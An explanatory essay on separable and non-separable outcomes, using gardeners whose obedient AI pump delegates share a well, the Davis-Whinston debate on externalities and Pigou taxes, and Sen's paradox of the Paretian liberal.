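# Separable and non-separable outcomes when AI agents act for many people at once

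## What it means for an outcome to be separable

An outcome is separable for a person when it depends only on what that person does. The amount of cash someone keeps in a drawer at home is separable, but the time a driver needs to cross a city at rush hour is not, because every other driver on the road adds to it. Economists and game theorists use the distinction to work out when people can decide separately without loss, and when doing so leaves all of them worse off than a joint decision would.

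The distinction matters for AI agents, programs that take a general instruction, plan the steps and carry them out with little supervision. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys what might happen to markets and firms once such agents shop, search and bargain for people. An agent might do something its owner never wanted, but trouble is also possible when every agent does exactly what its owner wants. Agents that act for different people use the same roads and markets, so what one achieves for its owner may depend on what the others are doing for theirs.

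### Two tanks and one well

Ada and Ben grow vegetables on neighbouring plots, and each has an AI program that runs a water pump. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, and a delegate is the AI agent or other software that acts for a principal. Ada is a principal, and the program on her pump is her delegate. In this example, both delegates obey perfectly, so each pump runs as its owner wants every day.

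Suppose first that each gardener has a separate 100-litre tank, which rain refills overnight. The pumps run for up to ten hours a day, so Ada can get 100 litres if her pump draws 10 litres an hour and 50 if it draws 5. Ben's pump doesn't affect either amount. Ada's water is therefore a separable outcome, meaning one that depends only on her own action.

Now both pumps draw on one well of 200 litres instead of the tanks. If both run at 10, the well lasts all day and each gardener gets 100 litres, as before. If Ben runs his pump at 30 while Ada stays at 10, the well runs dry after five hours, and Ben gets 150 litres and Ada 50. Ada gets half as much water as before, although her delegate has done the same thing. If she then also goes up to 30, the well runs dry in three hours and twenty minutes, and each gardener gets 100 litres again, at three times the effort. In general, when the pumps empty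 the well, a gardener running at speed *a* against a neighbour at speed *b* gets 200 × *a* / (*a* + *b*) litres.

An externality, or spillover, is an effect of one party's action on another party's outcome that the first party neither pays for nor takes into account. When Ben moved from 10 to 30, he gained 50 litres and Ada lost 50, and nothing obliged him to consider her loss. Real groundwater has the same structure. *Multi-Agent System for Groundwater Depletion Using Game Theory* (Huang, Janovsky and colleagues, 2016) models adjoining farms where water flows underground from one to the next, so no irrigator has an incentive to save any for later.

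Coupling is how strongly a change in one party's action affects another party's outcome. With separate tanks, the coupling between Ada and Ben is zero. At the well, when Ben pumps an extra 20 litres an hour, Ada gets 50 litres less, an average of 2.5 litres for each extra litre an hour. The loss per unit is largest at the start of the increase. When both pumps run at 10 litres an hour, a small increase by Ben reduces Ada's water by about 5 litres for each extra litre an hour. Coupling therefore varies in strength, and it can change as people change what they do.

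### When the neighbour's choice changes the best choice

Whether Ben's pumping affects Ada's water is one matter. Whether it affects what she should do is another, and to see the difference the example needs a price for pumping. A faster pump burns more fuel. Say that each litre per hour of speed costs, over the day, as much as one litre of water is worth to a gardener. Ada's gain is then her water minus her pump speed. With her own tank she gains 90 by running at 10 and only 70 by running at 30, whatever Ben does. At the shared well her gain looks like this:

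| | Ben runs at 10 | Ben runs at 30 | Ben runs at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada runs at 10 | 90 | 40 | 23 |
| Ada runs at 30 | 120 | 70 | 45 |
| Ada runs at 50 | 117 | 75 | 50 |

Suppose the pumps can run only at 10 or 30, not 50. Ben's setting changes Ada's gain by 50 litres, but she gains 30 litres more at 30 than at 10 whichever setting he picks, so she can choose without knowing anything about him. Her choice is separable because others' actions change how well she does but not which of her actions is best. Separable choices can still leave everyone worse off. Ben faces the same figures, so both choose 30 and each gains 70 litres, when each would have gained 90 if both had chosen 10. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma.

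Adding the third setting makes Ada's situation non-separable, which means that both her result and her best action depend on what others do. Her best speed is 30 if her neighbour runs at 10, and 50 if her neighbour runs at 30. Her delegate can no longer choose the best speed for her by considering only her own pump and her own wishes. It has to predict what Ben's delegate will do, and Ben's delegate has to predict what hers will do. The situation is also non-separable if the pumps can run at any speed, since the best reply to 10 is then about 35 and the best reply to 30 is about 47. Whether the situation is separable therefore depends on both the well and the actions open to the gardeners.

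Social psychologists can measure these differences with interdependence theory. Wildschut and Insko (2025), in *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition*, use it to split a player's outcome in a two-player, two-option game into three parts. Reflexive control is the average effect of the player's own choice, fate control is the average effect of the other player's choice, and behaviour control is the part that depends on how the two choices combine. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, the values are 20, 40 and 0. For the gardeners with settings 10 and 30, they are 30, 50 and 0.

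At least when each side has two options, these numbers determine exactly which case applies. If fate control and behaviour control are both zero, the outcome is separable. If the other player has some effect but behaviour control is smaller than reflexive control, only the choice is separable, because the combination effect is too weak to reverse the ranking of my options. If behaviour control is larger than reflexive control, the ranking depends on the other player's choice. For example, when Ada chooses between 30 and 50 and Ben may run at 10 or 30, her own choice makes a difference of less than 1 litre on average and the combination effect is about 4 litres, so her better option depends on what Ben does. The economists Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston proved, for pairs of firms, that a spillover is easier to correct when it doesn't change a firm's best choice.

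### What a perfectly obedient delegate secures

Whether obedience gives Ada control depends on what she is meant to control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway. On this definition, a person can control one goal but not another, even when the first is a step towards the second.

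Ada's goal might be for her pump to run at 10. If her delegate obeys her, she fully controls whether this happens, both at the tank and at the well.

She might instead have a goal about her own outcome, such as gaining 90 litres' worth a day. Controlling her pump is enough to reach that goal at the tank, but not at the well. If Ben runs at 30, Ada can get her 100 litres back by matching him, provided that he does not respond, but no speed gets her back to a gain of 90, and the best she can do is about 75. She can still influence her gain but can no longer set it, which Chin and colleagues would describe as a lack of requisite variety. They borrow the term from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback, and use it to mean having enough capacity to counter whatever happens in the environment.

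The third possibility is a goal about something the gardeners share. Suppose Ada wants the well to be half full at midday, five hours after the pumps start, as a reserve against fire. If both pumps run at 10, the well will be exactly half full, with 100 litres left. But Ada has little control over the water level, even though she fully controls her own pump. If Ben runs at 30, his pump alone will have taken 150 litres by midday, and the well will hold at most 50 even if Ada switches hers off and lets her beans dry out.

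Perfect obedience secures only the first of these goals, the one about the action. A good delegate also takes instructions about results, not just pump speeds, and AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. But trying does not guarantee success: if Ada and Ben each tell their delegates to bring home 120 litres, the delegates need 240 litres from a well that holds 200, so at least one must fail, however loyal and clever it is. Telling each delegate to get the largest possible gain does not help either. The delegates drive each other up to a pump speed of 50, where neither can do better by changing speed alone (a Nash equilibrium), and each gardener gains 50.

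### Control by the group

If Ada and Ben chose together, they would choose speeds of 10 and 10, because no other pair gives them a larger combined gain. Collective control is a group's ability to bring about the joint outcome its members would choose together. The gardeners lack it even though each fully controls a delegate, because Ada can pick only a row of the table and Ben only a column, and neither can pick a cell. Going back from 50 to 10 on her own wouldn't help Ada either, since her gain would drop from 50 to 23.

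*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each principal hands all decisions to one agent. It separates problems of control (the agent does not act as its principal would like) from problems of cooperation (the agents do not work well together). It proves that even with two players, two actions, and agents that share their principals' preferences and pursue them flawlessly, the only equilibrium can come arbitrarily close to wasting everything there was to gain. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each side might get 99 if both hold back and 1 if both grab, while a lone grabber gets 100 and the victim gets 0. Grabbing is always better by one point, so both sides grab, and each gets 1 instead of 99.

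This can happen even when people want nearly the same thing. Sourbut and colleagues construct a family of games in which the players' preferences become almost identical as the number of available actions grows, while the loss at the only equilibrium approaches the maximum. In a simple game with this property, two people each name a number up to 1,000. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named it gets a bonus of 2 that comes out of the other's share. Both want the lower number to be high, so they agree about nearly everything. Yet each does slightly better by naming one less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name the lowest number allowed.

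The loss from people choosing separately grows with the number of people. *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games* (Gilles et al., 2021) models a common resource of size 1 that *n* people can use freely, where heavier use today leaves less for the future. When each chooses alone, each takes 1/(*n* + 1) and gets a benefit of 1/(*n* + 1)². Three users take three quarters of the resource and get a total benefit of 3/16, though they could get 1/4 by taking half of it between them. With 99 users, the total benefit is about 1/100, roughly 4 per cent of what was possible.

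Collective control also needs the group to have some way of settling what it wants. This is easy to overlook with the gardeners because 10 and 10 is obviously fair. Agreement is harder in Sourbut and colleagues' own example, where two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 to each and a beach road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice for either car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. Splitting up would give 8 in total instead of 6, but one car would get 6 and the other 2. If the passengers share the cars' preferences, they are unlikely to agree to this as a one-off, but they might if they took turns, which would give each an average of 4.

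So a lack of collective control over a well or a road can be remedied. The gardeners could take turns, sign a contract, install a meter or put the well under a single manager. In the groundwater model of Huang and colleagues, a local limit on pumping slightly raised the irrigators' total gain. These remedies all act on the relation between the principals, whereas making either delegate more obedient does not.

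Großmann (2026) makes the general claim in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that "alignment does not compose," meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. He concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The gardeners example avoids that problem by assuming perfect obedience, but for the same reason it can prove only that such failures are possible, not how common they are.

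### Two questions about AI delegates

Separate tanks make outcomes separable by physical construction. Few things that people care about are physically separated in this way, but weak enough coupling may make their outcomes nearly separable. Herbert Simon's idea of near-decomposability covers such intermediate cases, describing systems whose parts interact strongly inside and only weakly with one another. The own share, the fraction of all influence on my outcome that comes from my own action, also applies to these cases.

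The second question is whether AI delegates change the answer. Gardeners who set their pumps by hand once each morning might stay at 10 for years out of habit, or take weeks to reach 50. Two delegates that read the water level every second could reach 50 the same morning. Hadfield and Koh point out that humans communicate at a limited rate while artificial agents can pass information to each other almost instantly, and they leave open whether agents that search on people's behalf will congest the places they search. There may also be more interaction. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that interactions between agents will come to outnumber those between humans. If outcomes shift from separable to non-separable, this would be one route to gradual disempowerment, the hypothesized process in which people lose influence over society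 step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI revolt.

The effect could also be the opposite. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents, unlike people, may be able to make their behaviour depend on one another's source code, and that in formal models this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Ada's delegate could then run at 10 on condition that Ben's program provably does the same. Real delegates could do this only if their principals, and the companies that build them, let them read each other's code.

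## Two firms whose costs depend on each other

*Externalities, Welfare, and the Theory of Games* (1962), by Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston, deals with firms that raise or lower each other's costs, such as two workshops on a small lake that each dirty the water the other draws. Under the standard remedy for such harm, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, the government taxes each unit of a firm's output by the amount of harm the unit does to others, so the firm has a reason to take that harm into account. Davis and Whinston argued that this tax works for one kind of spillover but not for another, depending on the form of the cost function, the formula that gives a firm's total cost from the two firms' outputs.

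Let q1 be the first workshop's output and q2 the second's. Davis and Whinston define a function as separable if it is a sum of functions of one variable each, so the first workshop's cost is separable if it has the form f(q1) + g(q2). If dirt from the second workshop, across the lake, clogs the first workshop's water filter, and someone has to clean the filter every evening however much the first workshop made that day, the dirt adds a cost that doesn't depend on q1, and the cost function is separable. If the first workshop instead has to purify every litre it uses, and uses more litres the more it makes, the dirt makes each unit more expensive. The cost function then contains a term such as q1·q2, which can't be written as a function of q1 plus a function of q2.

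When costs are separable, the neighbour's output doesn't change a firm's marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. The term g(q2) is the same whether the first workshop makes three units or four. A firm too small to affect the price expands until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for, so with separable costs it chooses the same output whatever its neighbour does. That output is a dominant choice, an option that is best for the firm whatever the others do. Like the gardeners with only two pump settings, each firm has a separable choice without a separable outcome.

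### A separable example

Let the price be 10 and the first workshop's cost q1² + 2·q2, with the mirror image for the second. (The figures here and in the later examples are only illustrations, and appear in none of the papers.) The marginal cost is 2·q1, which reaches the price at an output of 5. If both workshops make 5, each takes in 50, spends 25 on its own production and 10 on its filter, and keeps 15. The first workshop's profit for outputs of 4 and 5 looks like this:

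| | Second makes 4 | Second makes 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First makes 4 | 16 | 14 |
| First makes 5 | 17 | 15 |

Each firm gets one more by making 5 than by making 4, whichever output its neighbour picks. So both make 5 and get 15 each, though they would have got 16 each if both had made 4. Davis and Whinston draw a matrix with the same pattern, a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm chooses between the output that is best for itself and the output that is best for the pair.

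Pigou's tax easily fixes this. Each unit costs the neighbour 2, so the tax is 2 per unit. Each workshop now compares its marginal cost with 8 instead of 10, and makes 4 units. The tax office doesn't need to know what either owner expects of the other, because those expectations don't affect how much either makes. After paying 8 in tax, each workshop is left with 8, down from 15, so the owners gain only if the government returns the revenue in a way that doesn't depend on output.

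Montgomery's *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium* mentions two other works that built on the idea that separable spillovers are the easy case. Kneese and Bower argued in 1968 that separability makes Pigou's taxes particularly simple to compute, and Marchand and Russell showed in 1974 that certain liability rules lead to an efficient result if and only if the externalities are separable. The lake example suggests why liability would behave this way. Suppose each workshop must compensate the other for all the harm it does. With the separable costs above, the compensation a workshop receives cancels its filter bill, the compensation it pays works like a tax of 2 per unit, and it makes 4 units. If each instead does q1·q2 of harm to the other, they owe each other the same sum, the payments cancel, and the owners behave as if there were no liability.

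### When the best output depends on the neighbour

In the non-separable version, a product replaces the lump, and the first workshop's cost becomes q1² + c·q1·q2. Each unit the neighbour makes now adds *c* to the cost of every unit the first workshop makes. The price is still 10, so the first workshop's best output is (10 − c·q2)/2, or zero if that is negative. The owner needs a figure for q2 to work it out.

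Suppose each owner starts at 5 and then, every week, picks the best reply to what the other did the week before. The outputs of both workshops run as follows:

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.13 | 3.44 | 3.28 |
| c = 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When *c* is 1, both outputs converge to 10/3, where neither owner wants to change. Each workshop then earns about 11.1, for a total of about 22.2. The most they could earn together is 25, from any two outputs that add up to 5, such as 2.5 each. So independent adjustment settles somewhat below the best joint result, as it did in the separable example.

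With *c* at 3, the outputs don't settle. When the neighbour makes 5, every unit costs at least 15, so the best reply is to make nothing. When the neighbour makes nothing, the best reply is 5. Both owners reason this way in the same week, so the workshops alternate between both making 5, at a loss of 50 each, and both making nothing. Until an output hits zero, each round multiplies the distance from the common resting point by *c*/2, so the distance shrinks if the coupling *c* is below 2 and grows if it is above 2.

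The rule depends on how the owners adjust. An owner who lost 50 every other week would presumably notice the pattern and stop expecting the neighbour to repeat last week's output. Outputs also don't swing if the owners take turns. Starting from 5 each, the first to move drops to nothing, and the other has no reason to change. One workshop then earns 25 and the other nothing, depending only on who moved first. Separable costs avoid both problems, because an owner with a dominant choice doesn't react to the neighbour.

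### Taxes and the argument over equilibrium

Davis and Whinston thought that Pigou's tax fails in the non-separable case because nobody can predict how firms will respond to it. Under the milder coupling, where *c* is 1, the tax that leads each firm to make 2.5 units is 2.5 per unit, the harm that one unit does to a neighbour who makes 2.5. But an owner who pays this tax will make 1.25 units if they expect the neighbour to make 5, and 3.75 if they expect the neighbour to make nothing. According to Davis and Whinston, a policymaker would need to find out about "the psychologies of the managers, their 'taste' for risk, and so on."

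When the coupling is weak, this seems excessive. Under the tax, owners who adjust week by week end up at 2.5 each, whatever they guessed at first. The tax office needs to understand their psychology only to predict the first few weeks.

They also wrote that non-separable externalities "raise the possibility of the non-existence of equilibrium." Some pairs of firms do indeed lack a Nash equilibrium of the kind the gardeners reach at a speed of 50. Imagine a workshop that lives off its neighbour's waste heat and makes money only while the neighbour is running, and a neighbour that can't work through the workshop's noise and makes money only while the workshop is idle. In every one of the four combinations of running and idle, one of the two wants to switch. (John Nash's theorem says there is an equilibrium if they may randomise, which isn't much comfort to someone planning a tax.)

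But non-separability alone doesn't remove equilibrium. With *c* at 3, the swinging workshops have three equilibria: both make 2, the first makes 5 and the second nothing, or the reverse. Owners who start at 5 each and adjust at the same time never reach any of them. If they start close to 2 each, every round takes them further from that point.

Jetzer, in *On Internalizing Externalities*, calls the formal demonstration of 1962 "not unassailable" and recounts that Wellisz proved in 1964 that a determinate system of taxes and subsidies exists which corrects non-separable externalities. Davis and Whinston answered in 1966 that there is no general method for solving the differential equations in the proof. Jetzer replies that this does not invalidate the proof. That must be right as a matter of logic, since an equation can have a solution even if there is no method for finding it. A tax office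 does need a method, however, and Jetzer doubts that a government could gather enough information to correct externalities other than by chance.

The workshops with *c* at 3 show how both sides could have a point. One correct set of taxes charges the second workshop 15 per unit and the first nothing. The second closes, the first makes 5 units, and total profit is 25, the maximum. Each tax also equals the harm a unit would do, since a unit from the second would cost the first 3 × 5 = 15 and a unit from the first harms nobody. But a tax of 3.75 on both workshops has a resting point at 1.25 units each, where a unit does harm of 3 × 1.25 = 3.75. This tax also equals the harm, so measuring the harm would not reveal a problem, yet total profit is only 12.5, half the maximum. Under Pigou's rule the government sets the tax equal to the harm, but when the coupling is strong, more than one tax satisfies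 the rule.

This stems from a failure of convexity. A set of possibilities is convex if the halfway point between any two of them is also possible. Output of 5 from either workshop alone gives a total profit of 25, but the halfway plan, 2.5 from each, gives a total of zero. As Ericson and Kung (2012) note, William Baumol and David Starrett established in 1972 that externalities can cause such non-convexities in production. Economists long relied on convexity to prove that equilibria exist, but Ericson and Kung prove existence without requiring convexity in the aggregate, for production or for consumption. Non-convexity is therefore weaker support for Davis and Whinston's pessimism than it might seem. Hammond (1994) proves existence for economies with so many people that each has negligible control over the spillover, as with exhaust fumes in a large city. In his model a full set of Pigou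 taxes makes the result efficient only for a given level of the spillover, and getting that level right is a further problem.

Jetzer also corrects the 1962 paper by showing that a firm can have a dominant choice without separable costs. Suppose noise from the neighbour drives away customers, so that the first workshop earns 10·q1 − q1², less 10 per cent of that amount for each unit the neighbour makes. These earnings are a product of two terms rather than a sum. The workshop's best output is still 5 whenever the neighbour makes fewer than 10 units, because taking the same percentage off every option doesn't change which is largest. Jetzer calls such functions weakly separable. His theorem requires the factor that the neighbour controls to stay positive, and he concedes that this makes it less general than Davis and Whinston's analysis.

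Jetzer's main application is less convincing. He takes an example from the economist James Meade, in which timber plantations bring rain that multiplies a nearby farmer's wheat harvest, and argues that the farmer's best decision doesn't depend on the forester. That holds for a farmer who wants the largest harvest from a fixed amount of labour and land. But a farmer who hires workers for a wage will hire more when rain increases what each worker adds to the harvest, so this farmer needs to forecast how many trees the forester will plant. Davis and Whinston were writing about firms that maximise profit, and for such firms their reading of Meade seems right.

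### Whether a spillover can be separable at all

Two economists argued in 1976 that the separable case, which has looked well-behaved so far, is hardly possible. One of them, Montgomery, concludes in *Separability and vanishing externalities* that the assumptions needed for taxes and negotiation to work properly rule out externalities in any observable situation.

His reasoning starts from the firm's option to close. Under the cost formula q1² + 2·q2, the first workshop has a cost of 10 when its neighbour makes 5, even if it makes nothing itself. But a workshop that has closed for good doesn't clean its filter, so the formula can hold only while the workshop is open, and the cost must drop from 10 to zero when it closes. That drop is a non-convexity. The workshop can spend nothing and make nothing, or spend 14 and make 2 (10 for the filter and 4 for production), but it can't spend 7 and make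 1, because one unit costs 11.

Montgomery shows that every production technology behind a separable cost function contains a non-convex part of this kind. In an earlier paper, *Separable Externalities in Cost and Production Functions*, he found that the link between such cost functions and actual production is much less trivial than other economists had claimed. According to *Competitive Equilibrium with Separable Externalities*, a working paper that Caltech put online in 2017, the problem arises near zero output, and a firm's supply may jump. In the example, with the neighbour still at 5, the workshop can't cover its filter bill at any price below about 6.32. At that price its output jumps from zero to about 3.16, so no price will make it produce exactly one unit, even if that is what buyers want.

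This leads to the vanishing externalities in Montgomery's title. If a firm is free to leave, its costs avoid a jump at zero output only if producing nothing costs zero whatever its neighbour produces. When the cost is a sum f(q1) + g(q2), g must then be the same for every q2, so the neighbour's output doesn't affect the firm's costs. Separability, convexity and a real spillover therefore can't all hold for such a firm.

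The other objector was Baumol (1976), in *It Takes Two to Tango, or Sind "Separable Externalities" Überhaupt Möglich?* The German part of the title means "are separable externalities possible at all?" The proverb suggests why they might not be, since harm requires someone to suffer it, and the amount usually depends on what the sufferer is doing. Smoke from a chimney costs a laundry nothing on a day when it hangs out no washing, and the more sheets it hangs out, the more the smoke spoils. On that view, the natural formula for a spillover is the product c·q1·q2, which applies at every level of output, whereas Montgomery's difficulty arises only when a firm is close to shutting down.

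How much Montgomery's objection matters in practice depends on how close the workshops are to closing. At a price of 10, the first workshop stays open unless its neighbour makes more than 12.5 units, which the neighbour has no reason to do, so with two workshops the dominant choice survives. If four workshops share the lake and each adds 2 per unit to the costs of every other, there is no longer a dominant choice. When its three neighbours make 5 units each, a workshop that also makes 5 earns 25 before cleaning its filter and spends 30 on the filter, so it would rather close. The lake can support three workshops but not four, and their costs don't determine which one closes. Whether a workshop should stay open now depends on what its neighbours do, even though its cost is still the sum of one part that depends on its own output and another that depends on theirs. Some spillovers are lump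 sums that the owner can't avoid by closing, for example when a lease or a contract requires the owner to pay for the filter's upkeep whether or not the workshop runs. These are more plausible over a year than over a decade.

The theorem in the 1962 paper still holds. Neighbours cannot change the best output of a firm that stays open and faces a lump-like spillover, but they can change its earnings. The workshops in the separable example would each earn 25 without the dirt and 15 with it. The paper's claim that equilibrium fails outside the separable case does not hold as a general rule, but a similar claim does. Firms adjusting separately may not reach an equilibrium even where one exists, and this gets more likely as the coupling gets stronger. If Baumol is right about most spillovers, the separable case is the less common one.

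### Merger

Davis and Whinston's remedy was for the two firms to merge. A single owner counts the damage each workshop does to the other as an ordinary expense and sets both outputs together, so no one has to guess what the neighbour will do and the government doesn't have to calculate a tax. The firms have their own reason to merge, since the merged firm earns at least as much as the two did apart. In the separable example, the owner would run both workshops at 4 and earn 32 instead of 30. With *c* at 1, the profit rises from 22.2 to 25. The gain is largest with *c* at 3, where separate adjustment does worst. The owner then closes one workshop and earns 25, while the separate firms would earn 8 between them even if they managed to reach the equilibrium of 2 each.

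The examples fix the price at 10, which is reasonable when two workshops among hundreds merge, because their merger doesn't affect what customers pay. Merging is a worse remedy if the spillover links every firm in an industry, because bringing all of it inside one firm creates a monopoly. The merger would correct the harm the firms do to each other, but it would hurt buyers, since a monopoly gains by producing less and charging more.

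A contract could achieve the same result without a change of ownership, provided that the owners, or AI agents bargaining for them, could agree on outputs and enforce the agreement. With strong coupling, the contract would have to set a payment as well as outputs. If the second workshop closes so that the first can earn 25, the second workshop's owner will want a share, and the profits don't determine how large that share should be.

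## Two people who care about each other's choices

The two workshops on the lake harm each other through the water. People can also affect one another without any such channel, because they mind what others read, wear or believe. John Stuart Mill wrote of "a circle around every individual human being" that no government should overstep, which suggests giving each person full control over a private sphere. Whether this is possible is a question in social choice theory, the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into a joint decision.

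### One book and two readers

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no method of social choice satisfies two harmless-looking principles for every possible set of preferences. Both principles concern social states, which are complete descriptions of a society, down to the colour of everyone's walls. The liberty principle requires only that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states. A person is decisive over a pair if society may never choose the state she likes less while the other is available. Sen had in mind pairs that differ in something personal, such as whether someone paints her own walls pink or white, or sleeps on her back or her belly. The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that society must not choose a state if everyone prefers another available one.

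His example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for obscenity. Mr A is a prude and Mr B is not, and they rank the possibilities as follows:

| | Mr A | Mr B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | Nobody reads it | A reads it |
| Second choice | A reads it | B reads it |
| Third choice | B reads it | Nobody reads it |

Mr A dislikes the book but would rather read it himself than have Mr B read it. Mr B would also rather Mr A read it, because he thinks it would do Mr A good. Whether A reads it or nobody does is A's business, and he prefers nobody, so society can't choose that A reads it. Whether B reads it or nobody does is B's business, and he prefers to read it, so society can't choose that nobody does. The only option left is that B reads it, but both men prefer A reading it to B reading it, so the Pareto principle rules that out too, and society has no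 option it can choose.

Sen concluded that someone with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle. In 1976 he proposed a way to limit it, which Suzumura reconstructs in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007). People may have preferences that they don't want society to count. A liberal, in Sen's sense, asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit with what others want in their own spheres. If Mr A is a liberal, he withdraws his wish to read the book in B's place. The Pareto principle applies only when everyone agrees, so one liberal is enough to stop it from applying, and B gets the book.

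According to Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, the example isn't really about people running their own lives, since someone has to allocate the only copy. This is a fair complaint, but the conflict survives if each man has a copy. Suppose A loses 1 by reading the book and 2 if B reads it, while B gains 1 by reading it and 2 if A reads it. These figures, which are only an illustration, keep Sen's rankings and add the case in which both read. A's result comes first in each cell:

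| | B leaves it | B reads it |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves it | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| A reads it | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |

Mr A does better by 1 if he doesn't read the book, whatever B does, and Mr B does better by 1 if he reads it, whatever A does. So A ends up with −2 and B with 1, although both would prefer the outcome where A gets −1 and B gets 2. This is another prisoner's dilemma.

The two men could make a contract under which A reads the book and B doesn't. The philosopher Allan Gibbard discussed a similar case in 1974, about two neighbours choosing colours for their bedroom walls. One prefers white for his own room and the other prefers yellow, but each cares more about the other's room than his own. If each paints as he likes, the first has white walls and the second yellow, though both would prefer the reverse. Gibbard argued that each would waive his right, so society should choose the reverse.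 Suzumura finds this hard to accept, and asks why people should be assigned a colour for their own bedroom that they dislike unconditionally. His objection has force against a planner who infers the swap from a list of preferences, but much less if the neighbours have signed a contract.

Another remedy limits the rights themselves. Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, suggest letting a person be decisive only if their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. In Sen's example, B's decision to read takes A from his first choice to his last, and A's refusal to read does the same to B. If these effects count as strong, neither man is decisive. The trouble with this rule is that the more someone minds a neighbour's private life, the less say the neighbour has over it.

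### Matching and differing

Sen needed each person to be decisive over only one pair of states. Gibbard considered a stronger condition, which makes each person decisive over every pair of states that differ only in something personal to them. He found this extension natural because it would be odd to let Ian paint his bedroom pink when his neighbours' walls are yellow but not when they are blue. The stronger condition can contradict itself even without the Pareto principle.

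Two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. The first is a conformist who wants to wear the same colour as the second, and the second is a non-conformist who wants to wear a different colour from the first. With the conformist's shirt named first, they rank the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Conformist | Non-conformist |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | white, white | blue, white |
| Second choice | blue, blue | white, blue |
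| Third choice | blue, white | white, white |
| Fourth choice | white, blue | blue, blue |

Now let each person decide between outcomes that differ only in their own shirt:

- The conformist prefers white, white to blue, white, which rules out blue, white.
- The non-conformist prefers blue, white to blue, blue, which rules out blue, blue.
- The conformist prefers blue, blue to white, blue, which rules out white, blue.
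- The non-conformist prefers white, blue to white, white, which rules out white, white.

Every outcome loses to another, and the comparisons form a cycle. If both started in white and kept changing, each change would lead to an outcome that beats the last. The non-conformist would change to blue, the conformist would follow, the non-conformist would return to white, and the conformist would follow again, returning them both to white. The workshop that depends on its neighbour's waste heat and the neighbour that can't stand the workshop's noise have the same problem.

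Leaving aside indifference, each person may always prefer white, always prefer blue, want to match or want to differ, which gives 16 combinations for two people. At least one outcome survives in 14 of them. In the other two, one person wants to match and the other wants to differ, which creates the cycle. If either person's choice is separable, the other can respond to it and there is no cycle.

But a rule that grants rights in advance has to work for all preferences. Suzumura's work shows that rights over pairs of outcomes are certain to be compatible if and only if the outcomes contain no loop in which every step is a pair that someone controls and the steps do not all belong to the same person. Two people with two shirts each always produce such a loop, because the four outcomes form a square and each person controls two opposite sides. Sen's book example has no such loop, so the two men's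 rights are compatible with each other and clash only with the Pareto principle.

### Control over one feature

The philosopher Robert Nozick offered a different idea of rights in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He wrote that the exercise of rights "fixes some features of the world," and that any social choice must then work within those features. If I have the right to choose where I live, my decision to live in New York settles the matter, and no one needs to consult my ranking of whole societies. Peter Gärdenfors (1981) and Robert Sugden (1985) turned this idea into formal models. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura used it to criticise Sen in a 1992 paper, reprinted in Suzumura's collection.

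These authors describe rights with a game form, which lists the players, the actions open to each and the outcome of every combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. A right consists of permission to choose from certain actions, obligations on other people, or both. In the shirt example, the conformist may wear white or blue and nobody may stop him. If he wears white, either both people wear white or he wears white and the other person wears blue, but he doesn't control which.

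The 1992 paper defends this view with a case in which two people choose without knowing each other's plans or preferences. Suppose each picks the shirt whose worst possible outcome is less bad. The conformist risks his fourth choice if he wears white and only his third if he wears blue, so he wears blue. By the same reasoning, the non-conformist wears white. The conformist would have preferred both to wear white, which differs from the result only in his own shirt. If he is decisive over those two outcomes, society has violated his right in Sen's sense, although he chose his shirt freely. Gaertner and his co-authors think very few people would call that a violation, and this seems correct.

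Pattanaik and Xu make a further point with a similar example. If both people become gamblers and aim for the best that could happen, the conformist wears white and the outcome changes to white, white, even though only their attitude to uncertainty has changed. A rule that calculates a social choice from people's rankings can't allow for an outcome that changes while the rankings stay the same, but we should expect this when people dress themselves.

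The two accounts of rights would agree if the non-conformist owned only a white shirt, because the conformist's choice would then settle the whole outcome, and choosing a shirt would be the same as choosing between two outcomes. They also agree if the person's choice is separable. Gaertner and his co-authors call this a stringent condition that probably fails in many important cases. For instance, someone invited to a party may want to go only if a friend is going, but have to decide before finding out.

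### Sen's answer

Sen objected that people have rights over things they can't directly control. A Hindu may have a right to a Hindu cremation, though he can't arrange it once he is dead. Such a right is respected if the outcome is the one he would have chosen. Gaertner and his co-authors accepted this and widened their account, so that someone else may act for the right-holder in accordance with what he would have chosen. But they argued that hypothetical choice doesn't always settle whether a right is respected. If a Hindu wants to become a martyr and would gladly have the government execute him for his religion, the government still violates his rights if it does so.

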